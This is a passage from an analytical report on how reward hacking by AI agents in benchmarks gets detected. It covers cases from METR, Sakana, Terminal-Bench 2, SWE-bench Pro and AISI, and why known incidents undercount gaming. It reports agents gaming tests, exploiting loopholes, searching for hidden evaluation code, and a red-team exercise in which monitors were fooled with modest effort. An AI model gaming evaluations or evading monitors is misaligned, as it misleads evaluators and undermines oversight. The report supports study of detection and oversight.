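Scores alone could not establish gaming in any of the eight cases. METR found o3's runs through their scores, and someone may have found Sakana's kernels the same way, but in both cases people had to read the code. The submitted files were enough to establish gaming in those two cases, and action logs were enough for Terminal-Bench 2 and SWE-bench Pro. Cursor's reruns also showed that agents' scores on SWE-bench Pro depended on the loopholes. Security or network records exposed three other incidents.

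An outside auditor could have found four of the seven incidents. Sakana published its kernels, Terminal-Bench had logs for the leaderboard runs, and anyone with access to the models could rerun tasks from RE-Bench or SWE-bench Pro. An outsider could not have found the other three, because security records usually belong to whoever runs the test or to the victim of an attack.

### What known incidents leave out

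The table can include only incidents that someone detected, so seven out of eight is not a detection rate. Suppose agents game 100 tasks, and the gaming is visible in the actions in 60 cases and only in the reasoning in the other 40. Outsiders who can't read the reasoning find half of the 60 and none of the 40. They miss 70 of the 100 cases, yet all 30 known cases are detectable from actions.

The table also favours dramatic incidents. Three of the eight came to light because agents reached outside the test and triggered security monitoring. An agent that reads an answer file inside its own container would probably not trigger that monitoring, and a company that discovers such a case may not publish it. OpenAI, for example, reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face incident and found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation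 code. Outsiders know about these searches only because OpenAI investigated the incident and published the result.

Even good monitors miss cases. METR says its monitor "failed to flag a few obvious reward hacking runs" that it found by other methods. The overlap formula from the previous section also suggests that both of METR's methods missed some of the older Claude model's gamed runs. The monitor caught four runs and high scores exposed three, including two that the monitor also caught, so the estimated total is 4 × 3 / 2 = 6, one more than the five known cases. The sample is tiny, and the true number could easily be higher if both methods missed the least conspicuous runs.

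Gaming that an agent deliberately hides is especially likely to be missing from a list of known incidents. For the Frontier Risk Report, a METR researcher inside Anthropic played a misbehaving AI model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, but METR says the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. The monitors were looking for severe misbehaviour in general, not just specification gaming, and METR thought evading them would be very hard for the models of the time. Still, the test suggests that reasoning could matter much more for detecting concealed gaming than it did for the incidents in the table.

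AISI's assurance about its own results has a similar limit. After manual reviews, AISI says that to the best of its knowledge no model has successfully cheated in the results it reports. "Successfully" here means without being caught, so the statement can only mean that AISI knows of no such case. It does not show how often AISI's reviewers would recognise gaming if it were there.

After the July incident, AISI began checking past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. Random checks of passing runs, like those in the previous section, would let AISI estimate an upper limit on how much recognisable gaming remains in its published scores.
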